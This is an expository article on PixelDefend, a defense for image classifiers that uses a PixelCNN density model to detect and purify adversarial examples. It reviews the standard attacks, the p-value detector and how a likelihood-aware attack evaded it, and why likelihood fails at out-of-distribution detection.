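# PixelDefend: purifying adversarial images with PixelCNN density models

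## Background: adversarial examples and the PixelCNN

PixelDefend is a defense for image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels them. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *PixelDefend* and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The defense uses a PixelCNN, a neural network that assigns a probability to every image, to flag improbable inputs. It also changes each input slightly to make it more probable before the classifier labels it, a step called purification. Song and colleagues could not attack the whole system with the usual methods and took this as evidence that it was hard to attack. Within months, two other teams had cut its accuracy under attack to about 10% on CIFAR-10, the harder of its two test sets.

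CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, so a classifier receives an image as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers.

### Why small changes are enough

The length of that list largely explains why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the sum most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by εmn, which grows with n even though each value changes by only ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε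 = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the sum rises by 24,576 times m. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and the attack they derived from this argument, which takes little computation, does fool them.

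Limiting the largest change to any single value limits the L∞ distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this as a maximum change allowed to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. Other papers count the changed pixels (L0) or measure ordinary Euclidean distance (L2), and none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. The limit has to be small to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by half the color range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square.

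Papers state this attack budget, ε_attack, on two scales. Song and colleagues use a pixel scale of 0 to 255, with budgets of 2, 8 and 16 on CIFAR-10. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), whose *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is one of the two works that broke PixelDefend, use a scale of 0 to 1 and report a budget of 0.031, which they equate with 8/256. 8/255 also rounds to 0.031. Budgets of 2 and 16 become roughly 0.008 and 0.063. Budgets below are on the 0 to 255 scale.

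### The attacks

Song and colleagues tested their defense with five attacks, four of which use gradients. The classifier's loss on image X with true label y, written L(X, y), is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of L with respect to X gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

**Random noise (RAND)** changes each pixel value by an integer drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. It uses no information about the classifier and serves as a baseline.

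**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** is the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument. It takes one step of full size:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X, y)\big)$$

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)**, which Song and colleagues call the basic iterative method or BIM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X_n, y)\big)\big\}$$

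The clipping operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sets the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Song and colleagues adopted both settings. Mądry and colleagues' version differs mainly in that it starts from a random point within ε of the original image. They ran it from 100,000 such points around each of several images, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture depends on the attacker having usable gradients, which PixelDefend does not provide.

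**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. For a linear classifier with two classes, an exact formula gives this change, which is the perpendicular step from the image to the boundary between the classes. DeepFool extends this to networks by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moving the image to the approximate boundary, and repeating until the label changes. With more than two classes, each step goes to the nearest approximate boundary.

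**The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW)** also seeks a small change, but treats the search as a trade-off. In the form that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) sets out, it minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

where t is the label that the attacker wants and Z_i(x′) is the classifier's raw score for class i. The second term reaches zero once the score for t beats every other score by at least κ. The attack looks for the smallest constant c at which this happens, since a smaller c puts more weight on keeping the change small. An untargeted version accepts any wrong label.

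Song and colleagues clipped the DeepFool and CW images to the same perturbation limit as the other attacks. But these two methods search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, not the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Unless κ is large, they stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight further change to the image is likely to restore the correct label. PGD keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps, so it is a harder test of a defense that works by altering images.

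The main classifier in the PixelDefend experiments, a 62-layer ResNet, labels 92% of clean test images correctly without any defense. Noise with a budget of 8 lowers its accuracy to 87%, while the four gradient attacks with the same budget lower it to 15% (FGSM), 6% (DeepFool), and 0% (PGD and CW).

Figures of this kind are robust accuracies, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. Carlini and Wagner observe that one can evaluate robustness either by proving a lower bound or by constructing attacks, which give only an upper bound, and a loose one if the attacks are weak. Their example was defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on another network's output probabilities. It had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their new attacks succeeded against it every time.

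### Adversarial training

The main alternative to purifying the input is to change the classifier. Adversarial training does this by training the classifier on adversarial examples generated throughout training against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean images and FGSM examples equally. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this lowered a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

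Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a general formula. With θ for the network's weights and δ for the attacker's change, training should solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum fits the network to the worst images the attack can produce. They approximated the inner part with PGD, using 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. The choice of inner attack mattered a great deal, because with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. The PGD-trained network labeled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, which they called "still far from satisfactory". The 45.8% figure has held up better than those of most defenses. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defense in 2018, measured 47%, and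 found no reason to dispute the original claims. The figure is a useful comparison for the higher ones that other defenses reported.

Song and colleagues trained comparison classifiers on both FGSM and PGD examples. PixelDefend does not change the classifier, so they could also place it in front of an adversarially trained one.

### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker can read the system's internals, including its weights, while a black-box attacker cannot. The term "white-box" becomes ambiguous when a purifier is placed in front of the classifier. Song and colleagues use it for attacks with access to the classifier's weights, whereas Athalye and colleagues use it for attacks with access to both the classifier and the defense, except for the random choices the defense makes when it runs.

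Let f be the classifier and g the purifier, so that the deployed system computes f(g(x)). An attack on the classifier alone uses the gradient of f(x), ignoring g, and then submits the finished image to the full system. An end-to-end attack works on f(g(x)) and so searches for images that remain adversarial after purification. The main accuracy figures for PixelDefend come from attacks on the classifier alone. In the terms of Athalye and colleagues, an end-to-end attack is a kind of adaptive attack, meaning one built after the defense is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works.

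An attack computed against the wrong function can make a system look almost immune, as Mądry and colleagues' results show for a defense with no purifier. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack computed against the network itself. Its accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its score on clean images, when they computed the same attack against a copy trained only on ordinary images and fed the results to the robust network. Attacking only the classifier f carries the same risk when the deployed system is f(g(x)), which includes the purifier g.

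### The PixelCNN

The purifier needs some measure of how ordinary an image looks, and this is what the PixelCNN provides. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the model. It treats an image as a sequence in raster order, row by row from the top and left to right within each row, and multiplies together the probability of each value given all the earlier ones:

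$$p(X) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Within each pixel, the PixelCNN predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Any probability distribution can be written exactly as a product of such conditional probabilities, so the only approximation is in the network's estimates of them. Song and colleagues trained their PixelCNN on clean images only.

One network computes all 3,072 factors. Each of its convolutional layers computes the output at a position from a small window of the previous layer, using the same weights at every position. An ordinary window extends in all directions, so the network could predict a pixel by copying it. The PixelCNN therefore masks its convolutions by setting to zero every weight that would connect a prediction to pixels in lower rows or to its right in the same row. In the first layer, the mask also removes the connection from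 a color value to itself. Later layers can restore that connection because their input features at that position depend only on earlier values.

For each color at each position, the network outputs a 256-way softmax, which is 256 positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each possible value. The masks keep later pixels out of every prediction, so a single pass over a finished image yields all the factors. Generating an image is far slower because each chosen value must be fed back into the network before it can predict the next. PixelDefend's greedy decoding is slow for the same reason, since it rewrites an image one value at a time.

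Stacking layers with the original masks left a blind spot that could cover a quarter of the region a prediction should draw on. Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) removed it in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* by running two stacks of layers side by side, one for the rows above and one for the current row.

Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, changed the output as well. Nothing in a softmax encodes the fact that 128 is close to 127; the network has to learn this from data. PixelCNN++ instead posits a continuous color intensity, which follows a mixture of a few bell-shaped logistic distributions, and rounds it to the nearest whole number. The probability of a value x is then the share of the mixture that falls between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

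$$P(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{x + 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{x - 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and π_k, μ_k and s_k are the weight, center and width of component k. The interval extends to negative infinity at 0 and to positive infinity at 255, so no probability falls outside the range. A single component with center 128 and width 2 gives the value 128 a probability of 12.4%, 130 a probability of 9.8%, and 140 a probability of about 0.1%. Neighboring values automatically get similar probabilities. Salimans and colleagues found that about five components were enough.

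PixelDefend has been implemented with both designs. Song and colleagues took the PixelCNN++ code and put the softmax back. Athalye and colleagues wanted a model that was already trained, so they used PixelCNN++ as it was and converted its mixture into 256 separate probabilities. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in both cases the purifier chose from a list of 256 probabilities.

### Bits per dimension

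The probability of a whole image is far too small to handle directly, so the literature reports bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability divided by the number of pixel values:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(X) = -\frac{\log_2 p(X)}{3072} \quad \text{for a CIFAR-10 image}$$

A higher number of bits per dimension means that the model assigns the image a lower probability. One can read the number as the average storage that each color value would need under a compression scheme built on the model. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values needs 8 bits for each. The test images of CIFAR-10 average 3.0 under Song and colleagues' PixelCNN. An image with 3,072 color values would then need 3.0 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2^−9216.

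The division by 3,072 makes large differences look small. A rise of 1 bit per dimension adds 3,072 bits and so divides the probability by 2^3072, a number with 925 digits. Even a rise of 0.01 divides it by about 1.8 billion. The same arithmetic applies when comparing models by their average score on CIFAR-10 test images:

| Model | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 8.00 | 24,576 |
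| Multivariate Gaussian | 4.70 | 14,438 |
| PixelCNN, original | 3.14 | 9,646 |
| PixelCNN without the blind spot | 3.03 | 9,308 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 8,970 |

Most of those bits describe fine local detail. Salimans and colleagues restricted one version of their model so that each prediction could use only a small patch of nearby pixels, at most 15 wide and 8 high. It still reached 3.03 bits per dimension, but the images it generated lacked any global structure. Information about what an image depicts accounts for even fewer bits. Van den Oord and colleagues calculated that specifying which of 1,000 classes a 32×32 image belongs to conveys only about 0.003 bits per dimension, and giving the model this label did not change the scores much. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the label carries at most 3.3 bits out of about 9,216. A PixelCNN's score is therefore a very sensitive measure of whether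 neighboring pixels fit together, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

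## Detecting improbable images with a p-value

An image computed to fool one network often fools others too, which suggests that adversarial examples share some property that does not depend on the classifier. Song and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples lie mostly in regions where the distribution of training images has low probability, and that classifiers fail there because they saw too few training images of that kind. PixelDefend's detector is based on this hypothesis.

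Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Classifiers trained on the same images would all have the same gaps, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Song and colleagues compare the shift to training a classifier on MNIST and testing it on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of small color photographs.

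If the hypothesis holds, a detector only has to recognize improbable images and needs no information about the attack or the classifier. Many earlier detectors relied on the classifier's uncertainty or added an "adversarial" class to it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could bypass ten of the earlier detection methods. Song and colleagues took the pessimistic view that a classifier's output is meaningless outside the training distribution, so they used the PixelCNN instead.

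### From a rank to a p-value

The detector compares the probability of a new image X′ with the probabilities of the N training images X₁, …, X_N. Its test statistic T is the number of training images that the PixelCNN rates as no more probable than the new one:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,p_{\text{CNN}}(X_i) \le p_{\text{CNN}}(X')\,\big]$$

The null hypothesis is that X′ comes from the same distribution as the training images. In that case all N + 1 images are independent draws from one distribution, and X′ is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking. Ignoring ties, T takes each of the values 0, 1, …, N with probability 1/(N + 1). The chance of a rank as low as the observed one, or lower, is therefore

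$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

Suppose 499 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are no more probable than the new image. Then p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01, and a detector that flags every image with p ≤ 0.01 will flag about one ordinary image in a hundred. An image less probable than every training image gets the smallest possible value, p = 1/50,001, or about 0.00002.

This derivation does not require the PixelCNN's probabilities to be accurate. Any fixed score would give valid p-values, and a bad model would only make the test worse at detecting foreign images.

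The derivation requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the N + 1 images would not change their joint distribution. Strictly, the set-up violates this, because the PixelCNN was trained on X₁, …, X_N but not on X′. An overfitted model assigns extra probability to its training images, so clean new images rank too low and the false positive rate rises above its nominal value. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, as expected under the null hypothesis, so the effect was small for their model. Ranking new images against held-out images would avoid the problem.

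The test also flags only images with low probability. An image more probable than all 50,000 training images gets p = 1, however strange it looks. Song and colleagues state the alternative hypothesis as any difference between the two distributions, but their statistic can detect only differences that lower an image's probability under the PixelCNN. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction".

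### Results by attack

Song and colleagues computed adversarial examples against their CIFAR-10 ResNet with a budget of 8, about 3% of the color range, and plotted a histogram of p-values for each attack. The further a histogram departs from uniform, the easier the attack is to detect. They also drew ROC curves, which plot the share of adversarial images flagged against the share of training images flagged as the threshold varies. They gave no summary figures for the curves.

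The test worked especially well for random noise, FGSM and PGD. The p-values of DeepFool and CW images were also clearly non-uniform, but less so. Song and colleagues attribute this to DeepFool and CW changing images as little as possible.

How easy an attack is to detect has little to do with how much it harms the classifier. Random noise is among the easiest to detect, though it barely harms the ResNet. CW defeats the ResNet completely and is among the hardest to detect.

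Grosse and colleagues had also found, using a statistical test, that adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution, but their test required a large batch of suspicious inputs. The p-value test works on a single image, so a deployed system could apply it to each input as it arrives.

### Random noise and the covariate-shift hypothesis

The result for random noise fits poorly with the hypothesis that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because those images are improbable. If that were the reason, they should fail on noisy images too. Song and colleagues address this in an appendix. Under their PixelCNN, 175 of the 10,000 clean test images need more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 after noise with a budget of 8 is added. Almost all the noisy images are therefore far outside the usual range, yet the ResNet still labels 87.3% of them correctly.

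Some of this sensitivity to noise is unavoidable. A change drawn uniformly from the 17 integers between −8 and 8 carries log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits of randomness per color value, which no model can predict. Noisy images therefore need at least 4.09 bits per dimension on average (apart from values clipped at 0 or 255), compared with 3.0 for clean ones. This bound applies only to random changes, so an attacker may be able to choose a change that adds few bits.

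Song and colleagues respond that the ResNet's tolerance of noise comes from the inductive bias of the model, meaning its built-in tendency to extend what it has learned in some ways and not others. The training data do not guarantee it. To prove the point, they construct a second classifier, ResNet′, which returns the ResNet's label when an image needs fewer than 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label otherwise. A random label is right 10% of the time, so the expected accuracies are

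$$\text{clean: } 0.92 \times 0.9825 + 0.10 \times 0.0175 \approx 90.6\%$$

$$\text{noisy: } 0.873 \times 0.0126 + 0.10 \times 0.9874 \approx 11.0\%$$

ResNet′ is almost as accurate as the original on clean images but nearly useless on noisy ones. Evidently, a classifier's accuracy on the training distribution does not determine how it behaves outside that distribution.

That argument is sound, but it weakens the hypothesis as an explanation. Covariate shift explains why a classifier *may* fail on improbable images, but not why real networks fail on one improbable image and succeed on another that is just as improbable. Explaining that requires looking at the classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues do in their linear argument. Low probability is therefore not enough to make an image adversarial, but all adversarial examples could still share it, which would be enough for detection.

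### An attack that evades the detector

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, the second of the two works that broke PixelDefend. They used their own pretrained PixelCNN, which averages 3.02 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test set, and flagged every image above 4.68 bits per dimension. A fixed threshold is the same kind of detector as the p-value test, because the p-value depends only on where an image's probability ranks.

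They first confirmed the original finding. The threshold flagged 1% of clean images and 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced with a budget of 8. Those examples came from an attack that took no account of the detector. Uesato and colleagues then gave the attack a second goal. In the notation used above for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with Z_i(x) for the classifier's raw score for class i, the new attack solves

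$$\min_{x} \; J(x) + \lambda\,\ell(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$$J(x) = Z_{y_0}(x) - \max_{j \ne y_0} Z_j(x), \qquad \ell(x) = -\log p_{\text{CNN}}(x)$$

Here x₀ is the clean image and y₀ is its true label. J is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. ℓ falls as the PixelCNN assigns the image a higher probability. The constant λ sets the weight of the second goal relative to the first.

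At the same threshold, the detector now flagged 0% of the new adversarial examples. The PixelCNN assigned these examples higher probabilities than it assigned to the clean photographs from which the attack had started.

Several things make this possible. Because the PixelCNN scores a finished image in a single pass, an attacker can compute the gradient of the score as easily as that of the classifier's loss. PGD then follows the sum of the two gradients. The detector does nothing to hide its gradients, and the attack needs no special technique. (PixelDefend's purifier is much harder to differentiate.)

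An attacker with a budget of 8 also has plenty of room to both fool the classifier and make the image more probable. Each of the 3,072 color values can take up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted images can have as many as 3,780 digits. Fooling an undefended classifier uses little of this freedom, since Song and colleagues' ResNet dropped to 10% accuracy under PGD with a budget of only 2.

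Fooling the classifier barely conflicts with making an image more probable under the PixelCNN, because that probability depends almost entirely on fine detail. An attacker can alter the detail to raise the probability while pushing the classifier toward a wrong label.

So an image can be adversarial without having low probability. The low probabilities that Song and colleagues found are a property of images made by five particular methods, four of which use only the classifier while the fifth adds random noise. Flagging unusually *high* probabilities as well would not obviously help, since an attacker could replace ℓ with the distance between ℓ and its average on clean images to aim for an ordinary score.

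### When attacks are rare

Even against attackers who ignore the detector, a 1% false positive rate is a problem if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and α the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged images that are really adversarial is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

With d = 99.7% and α = 1%, the rates that Uesato and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD examples, a million inputs would give the following results:

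| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Attacks among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,970 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 997 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 9,999 | 1% |

A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that an image is 99% likely to be adversarial. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, about 99 of every 100 flagged images are clean. For even half of the flagged images to be attacks, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.01% while missing almost no attacks. With 50,000 training images, that means flagging only images for which T is 4 or less. Neither group reported a detection rate at a threshold that strict. Against the combined attack, the detector flags no adversarial examples, so every alarm is false.

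False alarms matter less if the system can still label the flagged images. A system that rejects them leaves 1% of ordinary inputs unlabeled. PixelDefend tries to repair flagged images and label them anyway.

### Foreign images with high likelihoods

More basically, the detector assumes that images unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution images, receive low probabilities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption a year after PixelDefend in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it fails, sometimes badly.

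Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that maps images to simple random noise, which makes it possible to compute an exact probability density for each image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow gave these averages:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| One uniform gray (value 128) | 0.589 |
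| Random pixel values | 15.773 |

Glow rated house numbers as *more* probable than the animals and vehicles on which it had trained. The difference from the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few outliers were not responsible. (The smaller gap between training and test images is the kind of overfitting that can distort a p-value computed against training images.)

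Nalisnick and colleagues found the same shift with variational autoencoders, with other pairs of datasets, and with a PixelCNN that had a softmax output, like the one in PixelDefend. Models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of grayscale clothing images, assigned higher probabilities to MNIST digits. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly assigned lower probabilities to CIFAR-10 images. The shift persisted throughout training, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

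Most house-number images would therefore pass the p-value test as exceptionally ordinary photographs. Song and colleagues used SVHN as their example of covariate shift, and it is now the standard example of one that likelihood cannot detect. The plain gray image's score also matters for purification, because making an image more probable does not necessarily make it more like a CIFAR-10 photograph. Without a limit on the changes, purification could wash the picture out.

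Later papers usually report the AUROC, the area under an ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and values near 0 mean that the score ranks the images the wrong way round. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and counted low likelihood as suspicious. They measured an AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN and 1.000 on uniform random noise.

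### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN images vary less around them. If q is the foreign distribution, p* the training distribution and x₀ their shared mean, a second-order approximation of the model's log-density gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

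The Σ terms are the covariances of the two sets. Near a peak, the second derivatives of log p are negative. If q also has the smaller variance, the product is positive and the foreign images get the higher average score. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the variances of the three color channels, summed over all pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

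For a restricted version of Glow, this approximation predicts a higher score for SVHN whatever weights the model learns. Nalisnick and colleagues call it crude, but it also predicts that moving any image's pixel values toward middle gray will raise its likelihood, which they confirmed when they tested it.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a second explanation, based on the geometry of high dimensions. A Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, has its highest density at the mean. But almost every sample lies about σ√3072 ≈ 55σ from the mean, where the density is lower by a factor of e^1536, because the much greater volume at that distance outweighs the lower density. Samples come from what information theorists call the typical set, where the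 negative log-probability is close to its average. On this view, SVHN images score higher than typical CIFAR-10 images for the same reason that the mean scores higher than a typical sample.

Serrà and colleagues explained the likelihoods mainly by image complexity. They took images of random noise, averaged them over blocks of increasing size, and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, until one block covered the whole image. They also compressed images from a dozen datasets with standard lossless formats. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.9 or stronger. File size alone would have been about as reliable as the likelihood for detecting images from other datasets.

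These accounts overlap, because images with little variance also tend to compress well. The complexity account has the most direct experimental support, and it is consistent with which parts of an image contribute most to a PixelCNN's code length. The typicality account is more contested, and later work by Zhang and colleagues attributes the failures to errors in the learned models instead.

### Repairs

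Each explanation suggests a repair. The typicality test flags a batch of M images when its average negative log-likelihood is too far from the model's entropy H, in either direction:

$$\Big|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\,\Big| > \varepsilon$$

Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H as the average over the training set, and set the threshold ε by resampling images held out from training. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did much worse when the likelihoods of the training and other images overlapped. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, assigned almost exactly the same likelihoods to NotMNIST, a set of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images in each. Larger batches cannot help when the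 average likelihoods are the same, and a defense like PixelDefend could not use them anyway because it must decide about one image at a time.

Serrà and colleagues' correction does work on single images. It subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's score:

$$S(x) = \mathrm{BPD}(x) - L(x)$$

A compressor can be treated as a general-purpose probability model that assigns probability 2^−b to an image it compresses to b bits. S therefore compares two models. It is low when the PixelCNN, trained on photographs of a particular kind, encodes the image in far fewer bits than a format designed for all images, and high when the PixelCNN has little advantage. A plain image takes few bits under both models, so simplicity alone no longer gives it a low score.

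Serrà and colleagues report the following AUROCs for their PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score is a single-image version of the typicality test.

| Test images | Low likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity-corrected (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-color images | 0.006 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.832 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.657 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
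| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.526 | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both repairs correct the grossest errors. Neither can tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose photographs have similar pixel statistics but show different things.

Ren and colleagues proposed likelihood ratios in 2019. The method works on the same principle as S but replaces the compressor with a second model, trained on randomly altered copies of the training images so that it learns the background statistics and little else. Dividing the original model's likelihood by the second model's removes much of the background's contribution. The method requires tuning two settings. Serrà and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.912 for it on SVHN.

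### Newer models and tests

The problem persists with better generative models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that an image's complexity also strongly affects its likelihood under diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) repeated the standard test with a continuous normalizing flow, a current type of model that smoothly transforms noise into images. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, its likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN, hardly better than PixelCNN++ in 2019.

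Bomatter and colleagues also retested the repairs. The two-sided score reached 0.790 on SVHN and 0.421 on CelebA, close to the earlier figures. With PNG as the compressor, the complexity correction reached 0.782 on SVHN, close to the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues had measured. Their better figure of 0.929 came from a stronger format, FLIF. But for a model trained on CelebA, the corrected score fell to 0.077 on SVHN, worse than the uncorrected likelihood. A fourth repair, which penalizes disagreement among an ensemble of models, had a reported AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its performance in 2019, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332. How well a repair works evidently depends a good deal on the model, the data and the implementation.

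Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that low likelihood is the optimal criterion when the foreign data follow a uniform distribution. The best possible test compares an image's probability under the familiar distribution with its probability under the foreign one, and if the second is the same for every image, only the first matters. Uniformly distributed pixels are random noise, which likelihood does detect perfectly. House numbers are nothing like uniform noise, and neither are images that an attacker has optimized. Järve and colleagues ask whether working with pixels is the problem, so they train their density model on the internal features of a ResNet-18 classifier.

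Bomatter and colleagues keep the p-value but don't base it on likelihood. They run their flow backward, from an image to noise. If the image is ordinary, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic measures whether the numbers follow that distribution, and another whether they are correlated. The test converts each statistic to a rank among held-out images, takes the more suspicious rank, and calibrates the result on further held-out images. This gives the control over false positives that Song and colleagues wanted, without reusing the model's training images. The AUROC rises to 0.946 on SVHN, though only to 0.671 on CelebA.

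The same experiments included 19 kinds of image corruption, and the results for plain likelihood help explain how an attacker can evade a PixelCNN. The AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. The model tends to assign higher likelihood to blurred photographs than to sharp ones. An attacker can therefore plausibly offset the likelihood lost to an adversarial change by smoothing detail elsewhere in the image.

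Likelihood and typicality are still used as baselines, for example in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity. But detecting foreign data, such as images of house numbers, is easier than detecting adversarial images, because an adversary can adapt its images to the test. Neither Serrà and colleagues nor Bomatter and colleagues tried their scores against adversarial attacks. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the repairs to likelihood all base their decision on one or a few numbers. An attacker like the one Uesato and colleagues simulated can add each of these numbers to its objective if it can compute or approximate the number's gradient.

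## How PixelDefend purifies an image, and the accuracy it reported

PixelDefend's purifier relies on the same hypothesis as Song and colleagues' detector. If an adversarial example is an improbable image close to a probable one, a small change that makes it more probable may undo the attack.

Formally, PixelDefend starts from an input X and looks for the image X* that solves

$$\max_{X^*} \; p_{\text{CNN}}(X^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X^* - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

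The constraint lets each color value in a pixel change by at most ε_defend, the purification radius. Song and colleagues set the radius to 16 for CIFAR-10, which gives each color value up to 33 possible settings. The number of candidate images can therefore be 4,665 digits long.

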